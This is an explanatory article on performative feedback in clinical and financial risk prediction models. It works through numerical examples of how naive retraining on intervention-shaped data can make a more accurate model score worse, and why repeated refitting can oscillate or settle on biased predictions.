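# Retraining on data shaped by the model's own decisions: why a better model can score worse

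## How a model's decisions change the data it is judged on

A risk prediction model is a formula that estimates the probability of a later outcome from recorded facts about a person, called features, such as age, current medication or past hospital stays. Statisticians fit the formula on people whose outcomes they already know. Hospitals, banks and schools use such models to decide whom to treat, lend to or help. If those decisions change the outcomes, the changed outcomes enter the data later used to score and refit the model. Performative feedback, or just feedback, is the usual name for the effect that a model's predictions have, through the decisions they prompt, on the outcomes and people in its later data.

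This worry is much older than machine learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace it to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would set off activity that changed the outcome it predicted. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, partly answered him by showing that if the outcome responds continuously to the published forecast, at least one forecast comes true after publication. Little of this work reached the people who build prediction models.

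In medicine, discussion of the problem grew in 2019, when Lenert, Matheny and Walsh warned that prognostic models would become victims of their own success. They proposed adding the interventions to the model. Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues replied the same year, in *Explicit causal reasoning is needed to prevent prognostic models being victims*, that this would fail without an explicit theory of cause and effect. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), first presented in 2020, introduced the phrase "performative prediction" and gave a general mathematical treatment. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) examined a narrower, practical case, in which analysts replace a model in use with one fitted on data that the old model has shaped.

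### One round, step by step

Liley and colleagues describe a yearly schedule for a model that predicts emergency hospital admissions. In January the model computes a risk score for every patient from the features on record, and family doctors receive the scores. The doctors act on them that month, perhaps by cutting a dose or treating high blood pressure. From February to November, some patients have an emergency admission. In December analysts match the January features to the year's outcomes and fit a new model, which goes out to the doctors the following January. Each such cycle is a round (Liley and colleagues say "epoch"). In the first round no model exists yet, so nobody can act on its predictions.

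The damage arises because the features were recorded before the doctors acted and the outcomes after, and the December file doesn't show what happened in between. Suppose a drug raises the risk of admission, the first model learns this, and doctors take their patients off the drug. The file still lists those patients as taking it, but few of them were admitted. An analyst who refits on that file will underestimate the drug's danger. Doctors may also have changed things that weren't among the model's features, which makes it even harder to work out afterwards what they did.

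Liley and colleagues also use influenza as an illustration. In a population that has never had the vaccine, the risk from influenza is assessed as high, and vaccination becomes widespread. A later assessment puts the risk much lower. A naive reader could conclude that vaccination is no longer necessary, when the risk is low because people were vaccinated.

Naive retraining means refitting a model on the latest data as if the model in use had not shaped them. Never refitting is hardly a practical alternative, because populations change, statistical methods improve and researchers want to add new predictors. Liley and colleagues therefore expect most models to need replacing eventually.

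### Two risks that look like one

In a hypothetical population of 1,000 people, 500 are at high risk and 500 are at low risk. Without treatment, 40% of the high-risk group will have the outcome, and treatment cuts that to 15%. The low-risk group has a 10% risk with or without treatment. Doctors treat only people whose predicted risk is above 20%. A model called Sharp, fitted before any model was in use, correctly predicts untreated risks of 40% and 10%. Doctors therefore treat the whole high-risk group, and 75 of its members have the outcome instead of 200. An analyst then fits a new model, called Refitted, to those records, and it predicts 15% for the high-risk group and 10% for the low-risk group.

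Refitted's 15% is correct for its data. It is the risk under the model in use, meaning the chance of the outcome once people have acted on the deployed model's predictions. The 40% is the risk without the model, meaning the chance of the outcome under usual practice. Harm occurs when somebody replaces Sharp with Refitted and takes the 15% as a reason not to intervene in the high-risk group. Sperrin and colleagues describe this mistake, in which high-risk patients appear low-risk because the prediction reflects what doctors did for similar patients in the past. They add that the problem is more pronounced when the model being updated was successful.

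The two risks need separate notation. Let Y be 1 if the outcome happens and 0 if it does not, and let X stand for the features. E[Y | X] is the average of Y among people with features X, which for a yes-or-no outcome is simply their probability of having it. The first model estimates

E[Y | X],

while the next one, fitted after the first score has gone out to the doctors, estimates

E[Y | X, do(first score)].

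The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In a causal model, do(x) simulates an intervention by replacing the rule that normally sets a variable with the constant x and leaving everything else unchanged (Pearl, 2012, *The Do-Calculus Revisited*). Observing that a patient takes a drug is different from giving the patient the drug, because patients who take it ordinarily have some reason to, and that reason may also affect the outcome.

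For Liley and colleagues, the action inside do(·) is to "compute and disseminate" the score. The score is a function of X, so it adds no information to X, but sending it to someone who can act on it opens a second causal route from the features to the outcome, and this changes the risk. In the example, E[Y | high-risk] is 0.40 and E[Y | high-risk, do(Sharp)] is 0.15. Once every patient's score goes to a doctor, the 0.40 is counterfactual and can no longer be observed in any patient.

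Risk without the model can also differ from risk without treatment. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Risks of Risk Assessment* that most models are built from observational data that include some patients who had already received the treatment in question. Sperrin and colleagues want the "treatment-naïve" risk, which is a person's risk if nobody intervened. The two risks are the same in the two-group example only because nobody there gets treatment unless a model's prediction calls for it.

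### What the feedback acts on

In Sharp's feedback, acting on a prediction prevents the predicted outcome. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) imagine an alert that forecasts dangerously low blood pressure within six hours in patients with sepsis. Clinicians respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, the blood pressure holds, and the alert is counted as a false alarm. More effective treatment therefore makes the model seem to overestimate risk more.

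Feedback can also bring about the predicted outcome. Balcarcel and colleagues illustrate this with ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood of patients whose lungs have failed. Suppose a hospital withholds ECMO from anyone whose predicted survival is below 10%, and a model predicts 9% for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. The patient does not receive ECMO and dies. After enough such cases, a refitted model predicts 0% survival for similar patients, which makes the exclusion seem more justified than it did at first. Perdomo and colleagues describe a milder case in banking, where a high predicted risk of default leads to a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Unlike prevention, which makes a correct prediction look wrong, this kind of feedback makes a prediction look correct whatever the risk would have been without it.

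In other cases the decision alters the features. A borrower's credit score goes up if they repay a loan and down if they default, so the lender's decision to grant the loan affects the score used in the next decision (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023, *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*). People may also change their features on purpose. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) mentions patients who exaggerate their symptoms at discharge because they know a high-risk label brings extra follow-up care.

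Finally, the decision may determine whose outcomes can be observed. Employers learn how good a worker is only if they hire that worker, and banks learn about repayment only from people who received a loan. Researchers call such data selective labels. Pagan and colleagues also describe a related case, in which a speech recogniser works poorly for non-native speakers. They stop using it, so the training data no longer includes their speech, and the recogniser may then get worse for those who remain.

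These mechanisms can occur together. One bank's model can raise some applicants' interest rates, change their credit scores, and prevent the bank from seeing whether the applicants the model helped reject would have repaid.

### Drift

Data also change for reasons unrelated to the model, such as an aging population or a new virus. From here on, "drift" means only changes in the population or its risks that the model did not cause. Usage in the literature varies. Balcarcel and colleagues use "model drift" for the change that the model causes, and Fybish and Susnjak treat "performative drift" as one type of "concept drift". A reader who sees the word in a monitoring report should check what it means there.

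Whether to refit a model that has become inaccurate depends on whether the cause is drift or intervention. Suppose a hospital's model predicted that 40% of the high-risk group would have the outcome, but only 15% did. If the disease has become milder, refitting on the latest data is the right response, but if doctors have been acting on the predictions, refitting repeats the mistake from the influenza parable. Liley and colleagues describe naive retraining as treating inaccuracies that come from intervention as though they came from drift. They also acknowledge that the two are difficult to tell apart in practice, and that doing so generally requires more frequent observations of the features than most datasets contain.

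### Three measures

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. For Sharp's high-risk group, before anyone acts on the predictions, it is 0.4 × (1 − 0.4)² + 0.6 × (0 − 0.4)² = 0.24. The same calculation gives 0.09 for the low-risk group, and the average over all 1,000 people is 0.165. *A Personalized Predictive Model that Jointly Optimizes Discrimination and Calibration* (2024) notes that the score's range depends on how common the outcome is. Once doctors treat the high-risk group, Sharp's score improves to 0.14, although its prediction of 40% for that group is now far from the observed 15%. The score improves because the outcome has become rarer, and rare outcomes produce small squared errors. Comparing Brier scores from different rounds is therefore risky even when it is clear which of the two risks the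 model was meant to estimate.

Calibration is agreement between predicted and observed frequencies. Sharp predicts a 40% risk for 500 people. Without treatment, 200 of them (40%) have the outcome, so the prediction is calibrated. With treatment, only 75 (15%) do, so it is not. This gap of 25 percentage points arises because treatment prevented 125 outcomes. In ordinary circumstances a gap that large would be alarming, and Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, argue that poorly calibrated models can mislead clinicians and harm patients. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show in a simple setting that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for decisions, because using it has not changed the outcomes.

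AUC (area under the curve) measures how well a model ranks people by risk. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI to support medical decisions* (2024) defines it as the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen person without it. Ties count as half. A useless model gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Without intervention, the high-risk group contains 80% of the people with the outcome and 40% of those without it, so Sharp's AUC is 0.8 × 0.6 + ½ × (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.70. AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so it would be the same if Sharp had predicted 90% and 30%.

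A good AUC after deployment is weak evidence that a model is doing any good. Van Amsterdam and colleagues imagine a cancer centre that reserves palliative radiotherapy for the patients with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. Fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws treatment from the patients who would benefit from it. Those patients die sooner than before, the survival gap between the two groups widens, and the model still separates them well.

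### Why an ordinary test set does not help

Statisticians usually set some data aside before fitting a model and score the model only on those data. This guards against overfitting, where a formula reproduces accidents of the records it was fitted on, but not against feedback. The people in an ordinary test set had the same doctors as the people in the fitting data, and those doctors received scores from the same model and acted on them in the same way. If 100 high-risk people are set aside from the round in which Sharp was in use, about 15 of them will have the outcome, so Refitted's 15% will look correct and Sharp's 40% will look far too high. A larger test set would only make this result more precise.

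Any error computed on data from a period when some model was guiding decisions is an apparent error, and it can even rank a better model below a worse one. To see the risk without the model, someone has to leave part of the population outside the model's influence. A holdout group does this: its members are people chosen at random for whom the model's prediction is not computed or not used. Of 100 high-risk people in such a group, about 40 would have the outcome, and Sharp would turn out to have been right all along. (Many machine-learning texts say "holdout set" for an ordinary test set, which invites confusion.)

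About 25 of those 100 people have an outcome that treatment would have prevented, so Liley and colleagues ask for careful thought about the ethics before anyone adopts the design. They also warn that if an organisation retrains naively and keeps no such group, its model may get worse from round to round and the organisation would have no way to notice.

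## How a better model comes to score worse: two worked examples

In the two-group example, three models rank in exactly the wrong order. They are Sharp, Refitted and a third model, Flat, which predicts 25% for everyone. That is the right average for the population, but a doctor can't use it to find the people at high risk. As estimates of the risk without the model, Sharp's 40% and 10% are exactly right, Flat's 25% is wrong by 15 percentage points for everybody, and Refitted's 15% and 10% are wrong by 25 points for the high-risk half of the population.

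### Scoring three models twice

The Brier score is easy to compute when everyone in a group gets the same prediction. If a fraction q of the group has the outcome and the model predicts f, the group's score is

q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f²,

which rearranges to

q(1 − q) + (f − q)².

The first term is the uncertainty that remains even when the prediction equals the group's risk, as with a coin known to be fair. The second is the squared distance between the prediction and the group's risk in the data at hand.

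Before deployment, q is 0.40 in the high-risk group and 0.10 in the low-risk group, so the first terms are 0.24 and 0.09. Sharp adds nothing to either. Flat adds 0.15² = 0.0225 to both, and Refitted adds 0.25² = 0.0625 to the high-risk group's score. Once Sharp guides treatment, q in the high-risk group falls to 0.15 and the first term there becomes 0.1275. Sharp now adds 0.25² = 0.0625 to that group's score, Flat adds 0.10² = 0.01, and Refitted adds nothing. Nothing changes in the low-risk group. The groups are equally large, so each model's overall score is the simple average of its two group scores.

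| Model | High-risk, before | Low-risk, before | Overall, before | High-risk, under Sharp | Low-risk, under Sharp | Overall, under Sharp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 0.2400 | 0.0900 | 0.165 | 0.1900 | 0.0900 | 0.140 |
| Flat | 0.2625 | 0.1125 | 0.1875 | 0.1375 | 0.1125 | 0.125 |
| Refitted | 0.3025 | 0.0900 | 0.196 | 0.1275 | 0.0900 | 0.109 |

Lower scores are better, so Sharp goes from first place to last and Refitted from last to first, although none of the three formulas has changed. The gap of 0.015 between Sharp and Flat is too large to be due to chance. With 1,000 people, its standard error is about 0.003, so a significance test would usually support the wrong order. Someone who watched only the trend in Sharp's score would see no sign of a problem, because that score improved.

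### The condition for a reversal

The same algebra covers any number of groups. Let p be a person's risk without the model and q the same person's risk in the data used for scoring. The expected Brier score of a model with predictions f is the average of q(1 − q) plus the average of (f − q)². The first average is the same for every model scored on those data, so it drops out of any comparison. A model f₁ therefore scores worse than a rival f₂ exactly when

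mean of (f₁ − q)² > mean of (f₂ − q)².

The ranking reverses when f₁ is closer to p, and so is the better model, but scores worse because its mean squared distance from the altered risks is larger than its rival's.

Here q now stands for the high-risk group's risk after treatment, and the low-risk group's risk is still 10%. Sharp's mean squared distance is ½(0.40 − q)², and Flat's is ½[(0.25 − q)² + 0.15²]. The two are equal at q = 0.25, so if treatment brings the high-risk group's risk below 25%, Sharp scores worse than Flat, which gives every patient the same number. Sharp scores worse than Refitted once q falls below 27.5%, which is halfway between the two models' predictions for the high-risk group, the only group on which they differ.

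No other model can have a better expected score on these data than Refitted, because its predictions equal the altered risks. With enough data and a flexible enough formula, naive retraining will always produce such a model. An organisation that compares its current model with a naive refit on the newest data should therefore expect a reversal if the current model was accurate and its use changed outcomes.

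A second form of the condition shows which models suffer most. Let e = p − q be the amount by which treatment cut a person's risk, and let f₁'s lead be the amount by which its mean squared distance is smaller than f₂'s. Expanding the squares gives

apparent lead of f₁ = true lead of f₁ − 2 × mean of (f₁ − f₂)e.

Sharp's true lead over Flat is 0.0225. In the high-risk group, Sharp predicts 0.15 more than Flat, and treatment cut the risk by 0.25. In the low-risk group e is zero, so that group adds nothing to the correction. The correction is therefore 2 × ½ × 0.15 × 0.25 = 0.0375. Subtracting it from the true lead gives an apparent lead of −0.015, as in the table.

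A model's score therefore worsens relative to its rival's when it predicts higher risks for the people whom treatment then helps. Yet a model meant to direct treatment to those people should predict higher risks for them. If treatment had instead lowered everyone's risk by 5 points, to 35% and 5%, the correction would have been zero and Sharp would have kept its whole lead, because Sharp and Flat have the same average prediction. When two models have equal average predictions, their ranking can reverse only if treatment helps some people more than others, and treating only those above a threshold can easily have that effect.

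### What happens to the ranking measure

AUC behaves differently because it depends only on the order of the predictions. For a model with two predicted values, it equals 0.5 plus half the difference between the share of people with the outcome who are in the high-risk group and the share of people without the outcome who are in that group. Before deployment, these shares were 80% and 40% for Sharp, giving an AUC of 0.70. Under Sharp's guidance, they are 60% and 49%, and the AUC falls to 0.56.

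If a stronger treatment cut the high-risk group's risk to 5%, below that of the low-risk group, the shares would be 33% and 51% and Sharp's AUC would be 0.41. That is worse than chance and worse than Flat, whose AUC is always 0.50 because all its predictions tie. Sharp's AUC falls below Flat's only when treatment pushes the high-risk group's risk below 10%, whereas its Brier score is already worse than Flat's at 25%. AUC is still not the safer measure, because Sharp and Refitted rank people identically and so have equal AUCs on any data. An evaluator who relied on AUC alone would have no reason to prefer the model with the correct untreated risks.

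Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in a two-group population where nobody was previously treated, AUC must fall if doctors start treating the high-risk group and the treatment lowers risk. The fall in Sharp's AUC from 0.70 to 0.56 is therefore a sign that patients benefited. If everyone used to receive the treatment and doctors withdrew it from the low-risk group, a fall instead means that people in that group are doing worse without it. So interpreting a change in AUC requires knowing whom doctors treated before they started using the model.

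Larger simulations indicate how far apparent performance can drop. In *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model*, Pajouheshnia, Peelen and colleagues (2017) fitted a model to 1,000 simulated people who received no treatment, then tested it on another 1,000. In the main scenarios, half the test group received a treatment that reduced the odds of the outcome, usually by half. Over 10,000 repetitions of each scenario, the average c-index (the same as AUC for a yes-or-no outcome) was 0.67 without treatment. Treating people at random left it almost unchanged at 0.66. It fell to 0.63 when people at higher risk were more likely to be treated, and to 0.59 when nearly everyone above a risk of 18% was treated.

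That last scenario most resembles the two-group example, with its fixed threshold. The model still predicted untreated risk as well as before, although a drop from 0.67 to 0.59 would ordinarily be a good reason to replace it. Calibration also suffered. The ratio of observed to predicted outcomes was 0.79 even under random treatment, and it fell to 0.49 when three quarters of the people received a more effective treatment and those at higher risk were more likely to get it. When Sharp guides treatment, its ratio is about the same, at 0.5, because it predicts an average risk of 25% and 12.5% of people have the outcome.

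### A better method that produces a worse model

The refitted model estimates the altered risks perfectly, and its only problem is that those are the wrong risks for deciding whom to treat. Liley and colleagues constructed a counterexample with a more serious problem. An analyst switches to a better method of fitting the model, and the new model estimates both the altered risks and the original ones poorly.

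Each simulated person has two normally distributed features. Doctors can change one of them, the actionable feature, but not the other. The true risk follows a logistic curve in the sum of the two,

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(sum of features)),

where e is now the base of natural logarithms. It is 0.5 for someone whose features sum to zero and climbs towards 1 as the sum grows. The training data contain 100 cases.

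The first model is crude and predicts a risk of 0.733 for people whose features sum to more than zero and 0.200 for everyone else. The second is a logistic regression, which is plainly the better method because it fits a curve of the same shape as the one that generated the risks.

Between the two rounds, doctors act on the step model's scores. They shift each person's actionable feature by 3 minus 6 times the score. A score of 0.733 leads to a shift of −1.4, which lowers the risk, and a score of 0.200 leads to a shift of +1.8, which raises it. A clinic that moved staff from its low-scoring patients to its high-scoring ones might have a similar but less drastic effect. The analyst then fits the logistic regression to the features recorded before the shift and the outcomes recorded after it.

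Because the data are simulated, Liley and colleagues knew every person's true risk. They could therefore measure the mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and the true risk, without using outcomes.

| Model | Interventions before fitting | Compared with | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step model | None | Original risk | 0.124 |
| Logistic regression | None | Original risk | 0.056 |
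| Logistic regression | Guided by the step model | Altered risk | 0.197 |
| Logistic regression | Guided by the step model | Original risk | 0.215 |

If nobody had intervened, switching to logistic regression would have cut the error by more than half. After the interventions, the logistic regression's average error is 0.197 against the altered risks and 0.215 against the original risks. Both are larger than the crude model's error of 0.124 against the original risks.

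One person's features sum to 0.5 and another's sum to −0.5, and their original risks are 0.62 and 0.38. The step model predicts 0.733 for the first person, so doctors lower that person's sum to −0.9, and the risk falls to 0.29. The model predicts 0.200 for the second person, that person's sum rises to 1.3, and the risk rises to 0.79. The analyst's file still lists the sums as 0.5 and −0.5, so the person who looks riskier in the file is now much less likely to have the outcome.

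Everyone with a sum above zero received the same shift, so the risk still rises with the sum among those people, as it does among people with sums below zero. The altered risk climbs to about 0.86 just below zero, drops to about 0.20 just above it, and then climbs again. A logistic regression can't fit this shape, however many training cases it has, because a logistic curve can only rise throughout or fall throughout.

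A more flexible method wouldn't help the analyst, because fitting the altered data well would take its predictions further from the risk without the model. A decision tree can split people at a cut-off and make separate predictions on each side, so it could reproduce the drop at zero and follow the altered risks closely. It would then predict about 0.29 and 0.79 for the two people, which are 0.33 and 0.41 away from their original risks.

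### Two meanings of "worse"

When an updated model is reported to "perform worse", one of two things may have happened. One is that the outcomes used to score it changed. Sharp, Flat and Refitted each made the same predictions before and after deployment, and their ranking changed only because the high-risk group's outcomes changed. A statistician could not fix this by improving Sharp.

The other is that the new model really is a worse estimate. The logistic regression's error rose from 0.056 to 0.197 even when measured against the altered risks, which its training data reflected. Its error against the original risks is higher still, at 0.215. Liley and colleagues write in their abstract that performance may worsen even if "model-fitting procedures improve".

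Both events occur in the counterexample, and they can lead an analyst to opposite mistakes. Suppose the analyst compares the two models on data collected after the interventions. The step model predicts 0.733 for the first of the two people, whose altered risk is 0.29, and 0.200 for the second, whose altered risk is 0.79. Over the whole population, its error against the altered risks is about 0.38, roughly twice the logistic regression's 0.197, so the analyst would keep the logistic regression. But the step model is closer to the risk without the model, with an error of 0.124 compared with 0.215 for the logistic regression. This is the same kind of reversal as Sharp's.

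Now suppose the analyst compares each model's error in its own round, 0.124 for the step model and 0.197 for the logistic regression. The step model looks better, and the analyst may decide that switching methods was a mistake. Liley and colleagues warn against the "incorrect conclusion" that the first model is closer to the truth, although their sentence names the wrong round. That conclusion is right about the two fitted models but wrong about the methods, because without interventions the logistic regression would have been much more accurate. A fair comparison of the methods requires fitting both to the same data.

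### From possible to common

The two-group example proves that apparent error can reverse a ranking, and the simulation by Liley and colleagues proves that a better method can yield a worse model. Both use convenient numbers. For example, an intervention with a shift of 3 minus 6 times the score is so strong that it makes a person with a 38% risk worse off than one with a 62% risk. Neither example shows how often these things happen, and estimating that takes data from real decisions.

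Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, found an apparent reversal in such data when they compared two ways of building a risk model. An "observational" model learns from every recorded outcome, whether or not anyone intervened, much as naive retraining does. A "counterfactual" model is meant to estimate the risk if nobody intervenes, and learns only from cases in which nobody did.

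The simulation included 100,000 people whose outcomes were known both with and without treatment. Treatment cut the risk to a tenth of its untreated level, and people at higher risk were more likely to receive it. If nobody had been treated, 40% would have had the outcome, but only 17% did. The observational model scored better on the recorded outcomes, but the counterfactual model scored better on what would have happened without treatment. Because the untreated outcomes were known, the counterfactual model was certainly the better one. The recorded outcomes reversed the ranking even though the simulation had no sharp threshold or perverse intervention.

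Coston and colleagues then turned to more than 30,000 calls to a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers decide whether to investigate a family, and the models predict whether somebody will refer the family again within six months. An investigation can lower that chance. On the recorded outcomes, the observational model again seemed better. To estimate what would have happened without investigations, they used a doubly robust method, which combines a model of who gets investigated with a model of the outcome when nobody investigates. By this estimate, the counterfactual model ranked families better and was better calibrated, while the observational model underestimated the risk.

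No one can observe what would have happened to an investigated family without the investigation, so this result is less secure than the simulated one. It relies on the assumption that the county's records capture everything that influenced both the call worker's decision and the later outcome. Coston and colleagues therefore also tested how well each model, though built to predict another referral, identified the investigated cases in which a child was later placed outside the home. The counterfactual model had an AUC of 0.62, and the observational model had 0.48, slightly worse than chance. If each model had selected about half of all calls for investigation, as was then the practice, the observational model would have screened out nearly half the cases that ended in placement, and the counterfactual model 27%. Social workers decide on placement, so this test partly measures agreement with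 their judgement. Still, a better fit to the recorded outcomes is a weak reason to use a model that misses nearly half of the most serious cases.

Other data give a more mixed picture. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, studied randomised trials, where chance decides who is treated. The outcomes of the untreated group give an unbiased AUC for predicting untreated risk. An impatient analyst might also compute the AUC in the treated group and average the two, weighting each by its group's share of the people. Chen and colleagues worked out when this average picks the wrong model. For each model, let σ be the covariance between the model's ranking of people and the effect of treatment on their risk, which is negative where treatment lowers it. The model with the higher average AUC is the wrong choice when

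its lead in average AUC < β × (its σ − its rival's σ).

Here β is the share of people treated divided by μ(1 − μ), and μ is the outcome rate among the treated. A model that places the people who benefit most near the top has a strongly negative σ, which lowers its average AUC. The Brier score penalizes Sharp in the same way, but with AUC the penalty can be too small to matter. If a coin toss had decided who was treated in the two-group example, Sharp's average AUC would be 0.63, still well above Flat's 0.50.

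In Chen and colleagues' experiments on simulated data, adding the treated group improved the ranking of models over using small untreated groups alone, because the extra data reduced random error by more than it added bias. On a set of 15,806 patients with urinary tract infections, adding the treated group made the ranking worse. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to their condition, which is more likely to hold in the patient data.

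Another comparison, between a newer readmission model and the older LACE index, used a hospital trial in which some patients received check-in calls after discharge. Including the treated patients did not hide the newer model's advantage. The averaged AUC could detect it with 80% power in a trial of close to 500 patients, whereas using only the untreated patients required a trial of more than 1,000.

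These trials probably understate the danger for a deployed model, because they assigned treatment at random. In simulations by Pajouheshnia and colleagues, random treatment barely changed the c-index, while treatment aimed at high-risk people lowered it considerably. Data collected while a model guides decisions will reflect targeted treatment, because the model is used to target it.

The size of the treatment effect matters at least as much. When a model that is exactly right about the risk without the model is compared with a perfect naive refit, the refit's apparent lead in Brier score equals the mean of e², the squared reduction in risk. The comparison is therefore most misleading when using the model has prevented the most harm. In the two-group example, the lead is ½ × 0.25² = 0.031. If treatment had lowered the high-risk group's risk only from 40% to 35%, the lead would have been 0.001,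 too small to detect reliably among 1,000 people, and the refit's prediction for that group would have been wrong by only 5 points. The refit would still have scored better on average, but choosing it would have harmed few patients.

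## What happens when refitting is repeated

Suppose an analyst in the two-group example refits naively at the end of every round. In the first round, doctors use Sharp and treat the high-risk group, and refitting to that round's records gives Refitted. Refitted predicts 15% and 10% for the two groups, both below the 20% threshold, so doctors treat nobody in the next round, and the outcome rate in the high-risk group returns to 40%. Refitting to those records gives Sharp again. The two models alternate for as long as the analyst keeps refitting, with 125 outcomes in every round that uses Sharp and 250 in every round that uses Refitted.

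*Performative Prediction made practical* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026) distinguishes two errors for any model in such a loop: the error on the data the analyst fitted it to, and the error on the data it then produces. As Brier scores, they are:

| Model in use | Error on the data it was fitted to | Error on the data it produces | Outcomes per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 0.165 | 0.140 | 125 |
| Refitted | 0.109 | 0.196 | 250 |

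On the newest data, the refit's error is always 0.031 lower than that of the model in use. After a round with Sharp, the errors are 0.109 for the refit and 0.140 for Sharp. After a round with Refitted, they are 0.165 for the new refit and 0.196 for Refitted. The analyst can therefore report an improvement every time while the organisation keeps returning to where it started. Refitted's error also rises from 0.109 to 0.196 once it is in use, which looks like drift and seems to call for another refit.

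No stable model exists here, meaning one that refitting on its own data would leave unchanged. If the model predicts above 20% for the high-risk group, the observed rate is 15%, and if it predicts 20% or less, the observed rate is 40%. Perdomo and colleagues give a simpler example of the same problem, in which the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 otherwise. Repeated refitting then makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

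An obvious remedy is to keep the old data and refit on everything collected so far. Liley and colleagues list the effects of this as an open problem, but they are easy to work out in the two-group example. With rounds of equal size, the prediction for the high-risk group goes from 40% to 27.5%, 23.3%, 21.3% and 20%. At 20%, doctors stop treating the group. The next round's outcomes then raise the prediction to 23.3%, and treatment resumes. From then on, doctors treat the group in four rounds out of every five, and the prediction approaches the doctors' threshold of 20% rather than the risk without the model or the risk under treatment.

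The same four-fifths appears in a more theoretical remedy. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) proves that a stable mixture of models can exist even where no single stable model does, and *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that calibration may require randomised predictions when people's response jumps. For the high-risk group, the mixture would predict 20% for a randomly chosen fifth, who would go untreated, and slightly above 20% for the rest, who would be treated. Observed risk would then be 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 15% = 20%, as predicted. But 100 high-risk people would be left untreated at random, and about 25 of them would have an outcome that treatment would have prevented.

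### Scores that settle and scores that swing

The two-group example is extreme because all the doctors switch at the same threshold. Liley and colleagues study a smoother response. Take patients who share the same recorded features, and let ρₑ be the score they get from the model fitted in round e. The first score, ρ₀, is their risk without the model. After that,

ρₑ = h(ρₑ₋₁),

where h(z) is these patients' risk once doctors have acted on a score of z. A higher score prompts more intervention, so h falls as z rises.

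The recursion assumes that the analyst fits perfectly, uses only the newest data and sees everyone's outcome, which lenders cannot do. It also assumes that doctors always respond to a given score in the same way, and that each round starts with new patients from the same population. These assumptions favour the analyst, so any remaining problems come from the feedback.

A falling curve crosses the line "output equals input" only once, at a score z₀ with h(z₀) = z₀. Patients given that score turn out to have exactly that risk. Whether refitting converges to z₀ depends on how steep h is. Close to z₀, each refit multiplies the gap between the score and z₀ by the slope of h. Because the slope is negative, the score moves to the other side of z₀ each time. With a slope of −0.5, a score 10 points above z₀ moves to 5 points below it, then 2.5 points above. With a slope of −1.5, the gap grows with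 each refit.

Liley and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that if the slope of h at z₀ is −1 or steeper, the scores do not converge unless they start exactly at z₀, and instead tend towards a permanent alternation between two values. Successive scores converge if doctors change their interventions mildly enough as the score changes, and risk changes mildly enough as the features change, that the slope of h is shallower than −1 everywhere in the range the scores occupy.

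For a convergent case, suppose a group's risk is 50% untreated and 10% treated, and doctors treat a share of the group equal to the score. A score of 30% means that they treat 30% of these patients. Then

h(z) = 0.5 − 0.4z,

with a slope of −0.4 everywhere. The scores run 50%, 30%, 38%, 34.8%, 36.1%, and settle at 35.7%.

At that point the model is perfectly calibrated on its own data, and refitting changes nothing. Its prediction is also 14 points below the risk without the model. The first model correctly predicted a 50% risk, which led doctors to treat 500 of every 1,000 such patients, and 300 of the 1,000 had the outcome. Under the settled model, doctors treat 357 and 357 have the outcome. Nobody decided that treating 143 fewer patients was worth 57 more outcomes, but refitting has had that effect.

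Liley and colleagues also give a case that never settles. For a patient whose risk without the model is 50%, they take

h(x) = 1 / (1 + (1 + x)⁸).

Starting from 0.50, the scores run 0.04, 0.43, 0.06, 0.39, 0.07, 0.38, and gradually settle towards alternating between about 0.09 and 0.33. The patient does not change between rounds. At a score of 0.04, doctors do little and the real risk is 0.43, which becomes the next score and leads them to do a great deal, bringing the real risk down to 0.06.

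The interventions in this case are small, but the exponent of 8 makes risk extremely sensitive to them. With an exponent of 1, the scores would settle at 41% within a few rounds. The slope at z₀ (about 0.19) is −1.05, which is barely past the limit but enough to keep the scores 24 points apart forever. An analyst could not easily tell beforehand which side of the limit a clinic is on.

### The general condition for convergence

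A real model has many parameters and scores many kinds of patient at once, so one curve is not enough to describe its refits. Perdomo and colleagues write θ for the model's parameters, D(θ) for the distribution of the data that result from using it, and ℓ(z; θ) for its loss, or penalty for error, on a record z. Each refit picks

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(Z; θ) over records Z drawn from D(θₜ).

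They call this repeated risk minimisation. It is naive retraining with unlimited data, repeated round after round. Their convergence condition involves three quantities.

- Sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data can move when the model changes. If two models' parameters are a distance d apart, their data distributions are at most εd apart. The measure is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other.
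- Smoothness, β, limits how fast the slope of the loss changes as the parameters or the data change.
- Strong convexity, γ, is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards as the parameters vary. A large γ means a sharply defined best model.

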